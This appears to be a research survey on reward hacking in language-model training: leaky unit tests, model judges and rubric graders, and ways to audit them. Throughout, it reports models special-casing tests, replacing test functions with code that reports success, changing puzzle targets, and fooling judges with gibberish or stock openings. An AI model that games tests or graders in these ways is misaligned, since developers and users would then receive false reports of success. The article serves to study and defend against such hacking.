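An honest mistake can pass the tests when none of them covers the case that the code gets wrong. In one SWE-Gym task, a patch passed every test but ignored one of the function's options. Nothing in the code suggests an attempt to deceive the grader, so a search for suspicious code would not find the mistake. Finding such mistakes requires running the program on more inputs.

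Special-casing can be just as crude in a large project as in the sorting example. One patch by Rajan's attacker was supposed to rewrite database queries in general, but contained a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another added a security option that rejected only the two arguments used in the tests. The SWE-agent-LM training data contained a patch that recognised the tests' random numbers and looked up the matching answers. A model has to know or guess the test inputs to do this, so hiding some of the tests makes it harder.

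Special-casing can be hard to distinguish from an honest mistake. The system card for Anthropic's Claude 4, which describes the model and its safety tests, uses "hard-coding" for code that outputs the expected values directly and "special-casing" for solutions that aren't general enough (quoted in a forum post by Taucher, 2025). Many honest mistakes also fit the second description. The distinction matters mainly for predicting the effects of training, because a model can reuse the habit of copying expected outputs on many tasks, whereas a particular bug usually affects only one.

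Interference means changing the tests, the program that runs them, or the problem they check. Running the tests from a clean copy that the model's code can't alter prevents much of this, and comparing the files before and after an attempt reveals edits. But an edit doesn't show that the solution is wrong, so the developer has to run the solutions against the original tests to find the true success rate.

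### What training does with weak tests

An audit can show that tests accept wrong programs, but not whether training with those tests makes the model worse. Zhang (2026; not the Zhang of the SWE-Gym study) tested this in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* by training Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small coding model, on 250 short Python problems from the MBPP collection. In one set of five runs, a program earned reward by passing the original tests, about three per problem. In the other set of five, it had to pass about 105 automatically generated tests per problem instead. Every run lasted 400 steps, and the two sets were otherwise the same.

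Zhang preregistered the study, meaning he fixed the main questions and analysis before collecting the data. He measured skill on 292 problems that the model had not trained on and scored both sets of runs with the larger group of tests.

The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward during training than the stronger tests. On the new problems, the models trained with the stronger tests did only 0.20 points better, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Before the study, Zhang had set 1.5 points as the largest difference he would treat as harmless. Both sets of runs improved on the starting model, by 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP problems. The extra reward did not reflect greater skill, but earning it seems to have done little or no harm to the model's performance.

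The identity $c = R(1-q)$ helps explain this. The share of rewarded programs that failed the stronger tests, $q$, stayed at about 15% throughout training, so the success rate $c$ rose roughly in proportion to the reward $R$. The weak tests made the reward too high, but its rise still reflected real improvement.

#### Predicting where the reward will leak

Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the model in a single round and measured what share of those passing the original tests failed the stronger ones. This share predicted quite well which problems would later produce false rewards. Its rank correlation with the share of false rewards during training was 0.80, and 0.79 after controlling for problem difficulty. On the 77 problems that the audit flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the stronger tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

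An audit of sixteen samples can miss a leak, especially on a hard problem where only one or two pass. Programs that the model wrote during training later revealed leaks in 74 problems that had looked clean. Repeating the audit on saved attempts is therefore worthwhile and requires no new sampling.

#### How many of the rewarded programs were wrong

Failing the stronger tests did not always mean that a program was wrong. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that had earned reward and then failed the stronger tests, using written rules for what counted as an error. Only 47.57% were wrong (95% confidence interval 36.4% to 60.5%). The others failed for reasons such as faulty tests, invalid inputs, arbitrary conventions and resource limits. A developer who trusted the stronger tests would have estimated the hacked share at about 15%, but it was probably closer to 7%. Developers therefore also need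 to audit the reference grader (a stricter grader used only for measurement).

The result also depended on how carefully Zhang checked the failures. His first set of rules classed 68.84% of these programs as wrong, and the figure fell as he identified more failures that the model had not caused.

#### Did the model learn to exploit the tests?

The model had an opportunity to learn to exploit the reward. In about 12% of the groups where any program earned a reward, every rewarded program failed the stronger tests, so training on those groups favoured only programs that failed. Yet such programs did not become a larger share of the rewarded ones over time, and the untrained model already made most of the same characteristic mistakes. On the problem with the most persistent errors, all 55 truly wrong programs were different, so the model was not repeating one exploit.

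Two other small models gave broadly similar results. For these models, 45% and 63% of the falsely rewarded programs were truly wrong, and the audit again predicted where they would occur. New 800-step runs with both models showed no growth in false rewards, although the data for one were too sparse to rule out a moderate rise.

All three models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the problems were short. A larger model trained for longer on more complex tasks might find something more systematic to exploit. The study also had too few runs to reliably detect a real difference in skill of 0.2 to 1.5 points.

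#### Larger software tasks

Zhang and colleagues obtained a similar result with a larger model and more realistic tasks. They trained Qwen3.5-9B for 80 steps on 512 tasks from SWE-Gym, with and without 493 additional tests spread over 143 of the tasks. On those 143 tasks, the additional tests lowered the reward by about 13 points.

Such a drop could mean that the model had learned less or that the grading was stricter. To find out, the researchers rescored the patches from the runs without the additional tests, this time with those tests included. The reward fell by about as much, so nearly all of the drop came from stricter grading. Developers who change the tests partway through training can use the same method if they still have the earlier attempts.

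The additional tests changed the model's scores by −0.1 and +1.1 points on two benchmarks it had not trained on, well within the variation between runs. This is weaker evidence than it seems that training with the original tests was harmless, because the additional tests caught only a quarter of the wrong patches. The benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong patches, so the scores could not measure whether the model had learned to write fewer of them. Zhang and colleagues also mention Arctic-SWE, which reported better results after strengthening the tests on 4,889 tasks but used only single runs.

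False rejections had a clearer effect. The researchers compared training on an ordinary set of 512 tasks with training on an audited set of the same size and difficulty, for which they had removed or repaired tasks whose tests rejected correct fixes. The audited set led to scores 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on the two benchmarks.

In one task, the bug report called for a warning without specifying its wording, but the tests required the exact sentence from the original project. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. Two reproduced the sentence and earned the reward, while four others failed only because they worded it differently. The update therefore favoured attempts that reproduced the sentence over others that had also fixed the bug.

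The training reward did not predict which set of tasks would improve benchmark scores the most. The researchers also tried the common practice of dropping tasks that the model never solves. This produced the highest reward but an average benchmark gain of only 0.9 points, compared with 1.4 for the ordinary tasks and 3.9 for the audited ones. Dropping unsolved tasks removes many bad tests, but the model was already learning almost nothing from those tasks. The bad tests that influence training are mostly on tasks that the model sometimes passes.

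### What training does when the model can change the tests

Interference can have much more serious effects. In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a programming-practice site. They deliberately left a loophole that let the model's code replace the function that ran the tests. The prompt mentioned the function but did not point out the loophole. Before training, the model exploited the loophole, or tried to, in 0.09% of its responses. In every run with no countermeasure, it learned to exploit it within about 80 to 100 training steps. After training, it hacked 79% of the time on a separate set of problems, and in another 14% of cases it replaced the test function even though its solution was correct.

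Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, adapted this setup for two other small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, and found that hacking does not always increase steadily. In roughly the first ten steps, the models often replaced the tests with ones that their own solutions failed. This earned little reward, and they then mostly tried to solve the problems honestly until about step 25, when they went back to replacing the tests, this time with code that simply reported success. The pattern appeared with all five random seeds for both models. A developer who audited the run only at around step 20 could easily have concluded that the hacking had stopped.

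The researchers compared these models with others that had trained on the same problems without access to the tests.

| | Phi-4-mini, no access | Phi-4-mini, access | Llama-3.2-3B, no access | Llama-3.2-3B, access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks when evaluation allows it | 2.5% | 99.9% | 1.9% | 78.9% |
| LeetCode problems solved | 15.2% | 1.2% | 6.8% | 1.9% |
| HumanEval problems solved | 68.2% | 57.3% | 48.7% | 43.2% |

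In the last two rows, the models could not change the tests. Phi-4-mini solved far fewer LeetCode problems after training with access to the tests. It may have lost the skill, or it may have kept neglecting the solution even when it could no longer change the tests. The drop was much smaller on HumanEval, a different set of Python problems.

Other models have been slow to learn this kind of hacking. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a number puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file with the puzzle and another with the tests, and can edit both. Checking the answer against the original puzzle gives the exact true success rate. Of eight models trained in this environment, only two learned to hack. The other six got better at the puzzle, even though they could edit both files throughout training.

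EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a similar difficulty. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, and included hints from which a model could in principle work out each exploit. Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Many apparent hacks were genuine but faulty attempts at a solution that passed because the tests were weak. Someone therefore has to read the programs to tell whether a gap between the reward and a stricter grader's score means that a model has discovered an exploit.

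### Why some runs produce hacking and others do not

A model has to find a loophole by chance before training can reinforce it. For Qwen3-4B on LeetCode, 0.09% is only about one attempt in 1,100, but a training run contains tens of thousands of attempts. The same trick then worked on every problem, so a success on one made hacking more likely on the rest. The exploits in EleutherAI's work differed from problem to problem, and the group suspects that Qwen 3 models do not readily generalize hacking across problems. The honest mistakes in the MBPP study were even less reusable, which may be why they did not spread.

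GRPO also reinforces hacks most strongly on problems that the model can rarely solve honestly, because it gives rare successes a larger advantage. If a hack is the only success in a group of sixteen attempts, its advantage is 3.87. If eight honest attempts also succeed, the hack's advantage is 0.88, the same as theirs.

Wu and Tang tested this idea in two ways. When they replaced the hard problems with easy ones, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never returned to hacking, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer, still did. They then limited how many correct solutions could influence each update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to hacking. A developer who makes the tasks harder during training should therefore check again for hacking, even if earlier checks found none.

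Exposure to hacking before reinforcement learning can also make a model more likely to hack. Developers often train a model on examples from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues collected solutions to their puzzle from OpenAI's o4-mini and, following common practice, kept those that passed the tests. About 1.2% of the solutions they kept had passed by cheating, though o4-mini had not been prompted to cheat. After training on this data, several models that had previously resisted hacking learned to hack during reinforcement learning. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ended up hacking 96.3% of the time, and its true success rate fell as its reward rose.

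When the researchers removed the cheating examples and repeated the training, hacking stayed near zero and the true success rate reached about 78%. Keeping only examples that pass the tests is not enough to remove the cheating, because successful hacks pass too. Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked at all even when trained on the same data with the cheating examples included, and the researchers could only guess why.

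The models also hacked in different ways. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen the cheating examples, almost always changed the tests. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, changed the target number to one it could reach, a hack that checking only the test file would have missed.

A model that has learned to exploit a loophole may still cheat after the loophole is closed. After training models on the puzzle, Khalifa and colleagues gave them ordinary Python problems from HumanEval and showed them some of the tests. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share of passing solutions that a model judge classed as cheating rose from 4% before training to 41% afterwards. The model cheated by special-casing the visible tests, which it had not learned from the puzzle. The judge's agreement with human reviewers was only moderate to substantial, so the exact percentages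 are uncertain.

### Developers' own training runs

Most of these experiments use small models and loopholes that researchers created on purpose. Developers have published less about their own training runs but have reported similar behaviour. In the 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic says that the model occasionally special-cased tests or, less often, changed them to match its code. Anthropic attributes this to reward hacking during reinforcement learning.

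This typically happened after the model had tried several general solutions and failed, for instance because the tests conflicted. That fits Wu and Tang's finding that hacking returns when honest attempts rarely earn reward. A faulty test can therefore produce both kinds of error, by rejecting correct code and then rewarding the special-casing that follows.

The problem was rare in normal use, so user testing did not reveal it, but automated classifiers found it in training transcripts. Anthropic advises users of the model to watch for repeated cycles of editing and testing a single file, comments that mention particular tests, and unexpected changes to test files. A developer could search training attempts for the same signs. This search would miss honest mistakes, and a model could special-case a test without leaving a comment, so the audit is still needed even if the search finds nothing.

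More recent figures are harder to interpret. According to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 reports signs that the model privately recognised it was being graded in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments prone to grader hacking. The blog describes 6% as actively exploitative. A model can recognise that it is being graded and still solve the task, so the 24% does not measure how often it hacked the grader. An online summary titled *Reward Hacking* gives a rate of 37.5% for Claude Mythos Preview on impossible coding problems, but these were separate from the training environments. A developer would still have to audit the rewarded attempts to learn how much of the training reward was unearned.

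## Checking a reward based on answer matching or a model judge

Checking an answer matcher or a model judge mostly means finding out which wrong responses it accepts, because a developer can't run a boxed number or a piece of medical advice on more inputs, as they could with a program whose unit tests they doubt. The developer also has to ask whether the model will learn to produce those wrong responses.

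### Planted errors in an arithmetic task

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, researchers at ETH Zurich trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these answers exactly, so the researchers could build a flaw into the grader and still measure the true success rate throughout training. They tried many flaws in separate runs of 500 steps, then tested the models on 500 new sums.

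| Flaw in the grader | Qwen solves | OLMo solves |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

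Random errors and planted false rejections mostly just delayed learning, although OLMo ended 13 points lower when the grader randomly rejected half of its correct answers. Both models kept learning even when the grader rejected every answer in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo began adding repeated English words that misled the language detector.

Accepting near misses produced a plateau. By about step 50, nearly every attempt was close enough to earn the full reward, so attempts at the same question had an advantage of zero, and nothing pushed the models to get the last digits right.

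The two words had very different effects, although the grader treated them identically. With "Certainly", the models put the word at the start of an otherwise ordinary solution, which was usually correct. With "python", they wrote Python-like code followed by an invented output, so training reinforced a way of answering that almost never worked. When given 16 attempts at each sum, Qwen solved 86.2% of the sums before training but only 4.0% after training with the "python" flaw.

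To predict such outcomes, the researchers asked whether responses containing a trigger (the feature that sets off the error) are better or worse than the model's other responses. If $S_t$ is the set of responses containing trigger $t$, and $A^*_i$ is the advantage that an exact grader would give response $i$, the trigger's "conditional advantage" is

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A^*_i$$

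It is positive if the trigger tends to accompany correct answers. The researchers measured this for three-word phrases in OLMo's responses before training, then trained 51 models, each with a grader that accepted any response containing one of the phrases. Four of these models illustrate the pattern.

| Phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
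| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases that accompanied correct answers spread during training and led to a plateau. A phrase that accompanied wrong answers was disastrous if it was already common. For example, "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. Rarer phrases of this kind tended to die out, probably because correct responses without them also earned rewards and were becoming more common.

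This explains why the grader's error rate before training predicts so little. The researchers compared a grader that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer with one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided grader made fewer errors at the start but left the models less accurate, apparently because it pushed them towards consistent over- or underestimation. The outcome also depends on the model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the flaw that ruined the other two models did not harm it.

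Using an exact grader for one training step in ten largely prevented the plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it for one in two. The models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning, so the faulty grader ended up accepting every answer.

The researchers chose the triggers themselves, and a developer can't compute the conditional advantage of a trigger nobody has thought of. But Gupta and Joshi's 58 studies support the broad conclusion as well as the arithmetic does. They also warn that almost all published error rates come from fixed sets of responses, so these rates may understate how many exploitable errors a model will find during training.

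### When a matcher checks too little

Rule-based answer matchers rarely accept a wrong number. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular matchers on mathematical answers from a strong open model. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, which corresponds to a hacked share below 1%. They more often erred by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected notation.

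That low hacked share applies to problems where the developer wants only the final answer. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied puzzles where the developer wants more than that. The model sees descriptions of trains, some going east and some west, and has to find a rule that explains the difference. If a train with a red car goes east and a train with a blue car goes west, a good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car". The grader checks whether the proposed rule gives the correct direction for each of the given trains.

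A model can pass this check by listing answers for individual trains, such as "train 0 goes east". This is the logical counterpart of special-casing, and it doesn't predict which way a new train goes. Some models disguised the list as a rule, for example by writing that a train goes east if it contains one of several cars identified by name.

#### Restating the task with new names

To expose such answers, the researchers rename every train and car but leave the colours, lengths and other properties unchanged, then apply the model's original answer to this equivalent puzzle. The rule "A train goes east if it has a red car" still works, but "Train 0 goes east" fails because no train has that name any more. The test needs only the answer, so an outsider can run it on a model whose reasoning and internal workings are secret.

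OpenAI's GPT-5-nano gave answers that passed the ordinary check but failed the renamed one on 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles. GPT-5 did so on only one. For GPT-5-mini, the number of such answers across all 1,000 puzzles rose from zero at the lowest reasoning effort to more than 80 at the highest. The models also took more shortcuts on harder puzzles, much as coding models turn to hacks when they can't solve a problem.

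Helff and colleagues describe the behaviour as specific to models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but not all such models showed it. The 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-3 had this training and took no shortcuts. OLMo-3.1, which had more of it, took 13 shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles. OpenAI has not published how it trained the GPT-5 models, so their comparison with older models is only suggestive.

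A controlled experiment gives better evidence. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps, one with the ordinary grader and one with the grader that renames the objects. They scored both copies with both graders, with a maximum reward of 10. For the copy trained with the ordinary grader, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The ordinary grader's score then kept rising while the renaming grader's score levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart. For the copy trained with the renaming grader, the two scores stayed close throughout.

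Renaming catches only answers that depend on names. If every eastbound train in a puzzle has both a short car and a red one, a rule about short cars will pass both the original and renamed versions, even if colour was the intended explanation. Catching that mistake requires testing the rule on new trains, just as catching an unintentional bug requires new test inputs.

### Adding a judge to an answer matcher

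When a matcher rejects correct answers, a language model can recheck the rejected answers to recover them. Huang and colleagues tried this while training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, using a small model to compare each rejected answer with the stored one. With an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model as the judge, the average score on six benchmarks reached 57.3%, compared with 55.0% for the matcher alone.

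The researchers then trained the judge specifically to compare answers, which made it a better grader. Among the answers that the matcher had rejected, the judge now accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%.

This judge was worse to train against. To track the true success rate, the researchers had GPT-4o regrade the responses to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. GPT-4o had agreed closely with two human reviewers on a separate sample. The training reward and GPT-4o's score stayed close until around step 450, when the reward rose sharply. GPT-4o's score later fell steeply. The model had learned to output text that the judge would accept, such as a single opening brace or a long stretch of gibberish. The best checkpoint from this run scored 55.6%, barely more than the matcher alone had achieved, and accuracy later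 collapsed.

The same judge failed on two other sets of training questions. The scores separated at about step 400 on a second mathematical set and at about step 200 on a set of general science questions. The best checkpoint from the science run scored 35.9% on a hard science benchmark, compared with 36.4% for the starting model and 41.4% after training with the matcher alone.

#### Attacking the judge first

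Huang and colleagues also attacked judges by pairing 471 problems with 13 kinds of worthless answer, including stray symbols, gibberish and assurances that the answer was correct. The specially trained judge accepted 35.0% of the answers that began with such an assurance, up from 21.7% before that training. Some small judges did much worse on particular attacks. Larger models were generally harder to fool, with some exceptions, especially among models specialised in mathematics.

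Judges that give a verdict immediately, without writing out any reasoning first, were much harder to fool. One of them, xVerify-3B, accepted at most about 1% of the main attacks. When the researchers trained a model against it, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's score. One explanation is that a worthless answer can steer a judge's written reasoning, and has less to influence when the judge writes none. xVerify had also been through special training, so such training doesn't by itself make a judge easy to fool.

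If a judge fails an attack, a model trained against it won't necessarily learn to exploit the weakness. The ordinary judge from the first experiment accepted 23.6% of the answers that consisted of stray symbols, yet the model trained against it never exploited this weakness. The researchers suspect that the model was too weak to find the trick. A developer therefore can't rely on that run as evidence that the judge is safe to use with a stronger model.

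### Judges that accept empty answers

Giving a judge the stored answer to compare with may not prevent training from collapsing completely. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), as reported by Gupta and Joshi, tested judges on responses consisting only of a symbol or a phrase that might open a solution. Llama-3-70B wrongly accepted these responses 80.6% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8% and GPT-4o 14.6%. When a model was trained against a judge with this weakness, 94.26% of its outputs became "Thought Process:".

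Huang and colleagues had found Qwen2.5-72B quite robust, with an average success rate of 1.2% across their attacks. The two tests used different attacks, and probably different problems and instructions to the judge. A low rate is therefore some evidence of how robust a judge is in the setup tested, but it does little to predict how the same model will do in another.

One successful training run is also weak evidence that other runs will succeed. In a study by Li that the survey also covers, ten runs that differed only in their random seeds were trained on mathematical problems against the same kind of judge. Five collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty responses. If each run has an even chance of collapsing, a developer who tries two will see no collapse a quarter of the time.

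These collapses are easy to notice because anyone who reads a few responses will see that they are empty. A judge can also reward style, which is harder to spot. In one experiment the survey cites, researchers trained a model against a judge of individual reasoning steps, and 43% of the gain in reward disappeared when they rephrased the model's responses. As with renaming the trains, if the meaning stays the same and the score drops, the judge was rewarding the wording.

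#### The judge in Gaia2

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes an exploit that arose during training on more realistic tasks. Gaia2 is a set of assignments for AI agents on a simulated smartphone, such as finding out which contact the user meets most often. Its grader compares each action that changes something, like sending an email, with a list of expected actions. It requires exact matches for items such as email identifiers and uses a model judge for free text.

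In search tasks, the only such action is the final message to the user, so the reward depended heavily on the judge. During reinforcement learning, the agent began filling this message with increasingly complicated template code. In one case, the judge accepted a message that was meant to name the user's most common contact but had nested conditions in place of the name. The researchers added a second check of whether the message's style was suitable. They report that this stopped the exploit in later experiments, but give no figures.

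They also compared the full grader with a simpler one, built on the same language model, in which a judge read all the agent's actions and the criteria together. On 450 attempts labelled by hand, 47% of those the simpler grader accepted were wrong, against 1% for the full one. Restricting the judge to questions that exact rules can't settle greatly reduced the share of wrong acceptances. But the agents that produced these attempts had not trained against either grader, and a style check blocks only one known trick, so neither result rules out a new exploit.

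### Auditing a grader before training

If error rates predict little, a developer needs something else to measure before a run. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure based on how graders rank responses. The researchers worked with programs that allow or block an AI agent's actions according to ten features, such as the tool it wants to use and the user's role. The model has to explain a decision by naming the features responsible. Because there are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, the researchers could compute every smallest set of features that is enough to force the decision, and score each explanation exactly.

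Their audit uses pairs of ready-made explanations of known quality to measure "selection error", the chance that the grader prefers the worse of the two, with ties counting as half. This measure suits GRPO because a grader that marks every response 0.3 too low produces the same advantages as a perfect one.

The audit also records whether the grader is "optimistic" (its scores are too high on average) or "pessimistic" (too low). The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each of several faulty graders. Its exact score was 0.731 at the start. Where two numbers appear below, they come from separate runs.

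| What the grader rewards | Selection error | Its own score at the end | Exact score on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right features (exact grader) | 0 | 0.932, 0.887 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Any set of features that forces the decision | 0.208 | 1.000, 0.988 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Including the right features, however many others | 0.132 | 1.000 | 0.692 |
| The right decision, whatever the reasons | 0.504 | 1.000 | 0.714 |
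| The right features, each misread 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.515, 0.346 | 0.678, 0.648 |

The second and third graders score too generously, and the model exploited both by padding its explanations. In one example, it cited eight features when only three determined the decision. The eight included all three, so the second grader did not penalize the explanation. The exact score combines the share of cited features that are right (3/8) with the share of right features that are cited (1), giving about 0.55.

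The fourth grader failed differently because the model almost always stated the decision correctly. Every attempt therefore earned full reward, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. Random misreading made learning worse but gave the model nothing to exploit, and the grader's scores ended below the true scores.

Some graders that looked bad did no harm. One used outdated decision rules and scored the model's explanations far too low, but it ranked them almost correctly. Its two runs ended at 0.875 and 0.840, about as high as those with the exact grader. A run with a language-model judge ended at 0.865. The researchers had informally expected the model to hack this judge because its scores were too high at the start of training. The audit had found a selection error of only 0.090 and scores that were slightly too low on average, and it correctly predicted that the model would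 not hack the judge. This was a single run with one judge.

To combine the measurements, they fitted the loss in exact score, compared with training on the exact grader, to

$$\text{loss} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

Here $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of training steps in which attempts at the same question received different scores. A developer can estimate $u$ from a short trial run. The constant $\beta$ was 1.81 for optimistic graders and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, so the same amount of misranking did over twice as much harm when the grader was too generous.

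The constants cannot be used elsewhere. The researchers fitted them after the first set of runs had finished, and a second set with different software gave values of 0.57 and 0.18. In the second set, the grader that accepts any sufficient list of features reduced the model's performance by 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the first, and none of the explanations the researchers tested accounted for the difference. The direction of the effects was the same in both sets. All ten repeat runs with this grader ended below those with the exact grader, seven of them by a clear margin, and optimistic graders again reduced performance more for the same selection error.

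This is encouraging, but the audit included padded explanations because the researchers already knew to worry about padding. Without those examples, the second grader would probably have scored much better. On a task with no exact answer, people would also have to decide which response in each pair is better. The largest model in the study had only 4 billion parameters, and a stronger one may find tricks that the audit doesn't include.

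### Judges with a list of criteria

For open-ended questions, developers often give the judge a rubric, which is a list of criteria written for each question. In medicine, a criterion might require the response to name a drug and warn about a side effect. The judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. This can fail because the judge misapplies the criteria or because the criteria leave something out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) designed their experiments to separate these two causes.

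The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. To detect the judge's mistakes, they had a panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) grade the same responses by the same criteria. The panel played no part in the training. Before training, the weak judge had agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, and the strong judge on 92% of both.

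#### Newly credited criteria

The researchers compared checkpoints 25 steps apart and selected the criteria that the training judge credited at the later checkpoint but not at the earlier one. They then calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected. This limits the measure to what the model had apparently just learned.

With the weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that were wrongly credited rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The weak judge's reward climbed steeply in both subjects, while the panel's improved much less and then levelled off. With the strong judge, the wrongly credited share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger models of 14 and 32 billion parameters trained with the weak judge followed nearly the same course as the small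 one.

The increase from 39% to 65% is more informative than either figure alone. A judge that scores borderline responses inconsistently will credit a criterion at one checkpoint and not at another, and some of these changes will count as new errors even if the model has learned nothing. Neither figure is the share of all credited criteria that were hacked.

Requiring all three panel members to reject a criterion makes the estimate cautious. The researchers treat it as a lower bound, but that holds only if the panel is right whenever it is unanimous. The panel members agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other, but models can make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading judges provide only about as much information as two independent ones because their errors overlap.

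Results were similar on HealthBench, an outside benchmark that scores medical conversations by criteria that physicians wrote. With the weak judge, the model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while with the strong judge it was still rising at the end of training. The weak judge's reward did not indicate that step 200 would have been a good place to stop.

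The researchers then examined 53,447 wrongly credited criteria and found three types of error, which were about equally common. The judge credited a response that met only part of a criterion, such as one that named the drug but omitted the side effect, inferred something the response never stated, or accepted a general discussion of the topic in place of the specific point. The strong judge made about a seventh as many errors, but in almost the same proportions. Someone auditing a judge could look for these errors first, starting with criteria that contain "and".

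### When the criteria are incomplete

A better judge can't penalise faults that the criteria don't mention. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the untrained model's responses with those of the medical model trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when given the criteria, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when judging without them.

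On a seven-point scale, the trained model's responses scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 2.91 lower for conciseness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 0.85 lower for factual correctness. The model had learned to include more of the content the criteria required, but it also added a lot of other material, and its responses contained more false statements as they grew longer.

The criteria made this a sensible strategy. About 90% of their weight was for including something in the response, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for accuracy or avoiding something. Listing the facts a good answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. Over the run, the share of inclusion criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for accuracy and avoidance slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%. The researchers didn't test whether changing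 the balance would fix the problem, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

The same model's HealthBench score had kept rising until the end of training. Like the training grader, HealthBench scores responses against lists of criteria, and about three quarters of the criteria's weight rewards responses for including something. A reference grader built the same way as the training grader can miss the same problems, even if different people wrote the criteria and a better model applies them. Comparing whole responses without a list is a useful additional check, although those judgements have their own biases.

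#### Rules that a program can check

A program can check a rule perfectly and still reward a poor answer if the rule is incomplete. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, studied prompts that combine a request with a requirement on the answer's form. In one example, the response had to include exactly five numbers. Without this requirement, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a full explanation, which three judges scored 9.33 out of 10 on average. With it, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and scored 2.00. The program that checks the requirement correctly gave this reply full marks, because it contained exactly five numbers.

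Yoon and colleagues trained small models in five configurations on such requirements. On new prompts, the average share of requirements met rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, but response quality, as judged by GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. Some published rankings measure the ability to follow instructions by the share of requirements met, and a developer who tracked only that share would have considered the training a success.

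They reduced the damage by also rewarding the probability that the original model assigns to the response when given only the request. This probability is usually low for a response that ignores the request. When the researchers rewarded it without limit, the models learned to produce repetitive text, which is highly predictable. The researchers therefore gave a bonus only within a range set by the original model's own responses, and no reward at all above that range. The models then met 34.6% of the requirements, a smaller gain, but their average quality was 4.59, about the same as before training.

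### A warning sign from the model's own probabilities

Running three large judges at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a cheaper sign that training had stopped helping, and found one in the probabilities that the model assigns to its own text. They show the model a question $x$ together with its criteria $C$ and have it write a response $o$. They then calculate how probable that response is with and without the criteria in the prompt:

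$$\Delta = \text{average of}\ \big[\log p(o \mid x) - \log p(o \mid x, C)\big]$$

Each logarithm is averaged over the tokens in a response (the short pieces of text that the model produces), and the outer average covers ten responses to each of 300 questions. $\Delta$ is normally negative, because the model is more likely to write such a response when it can see the criteria. It moves towards zero as the model learns to write the same way without the criteria as with them. The researchers call $\Delta$ the "self-internalization gap".

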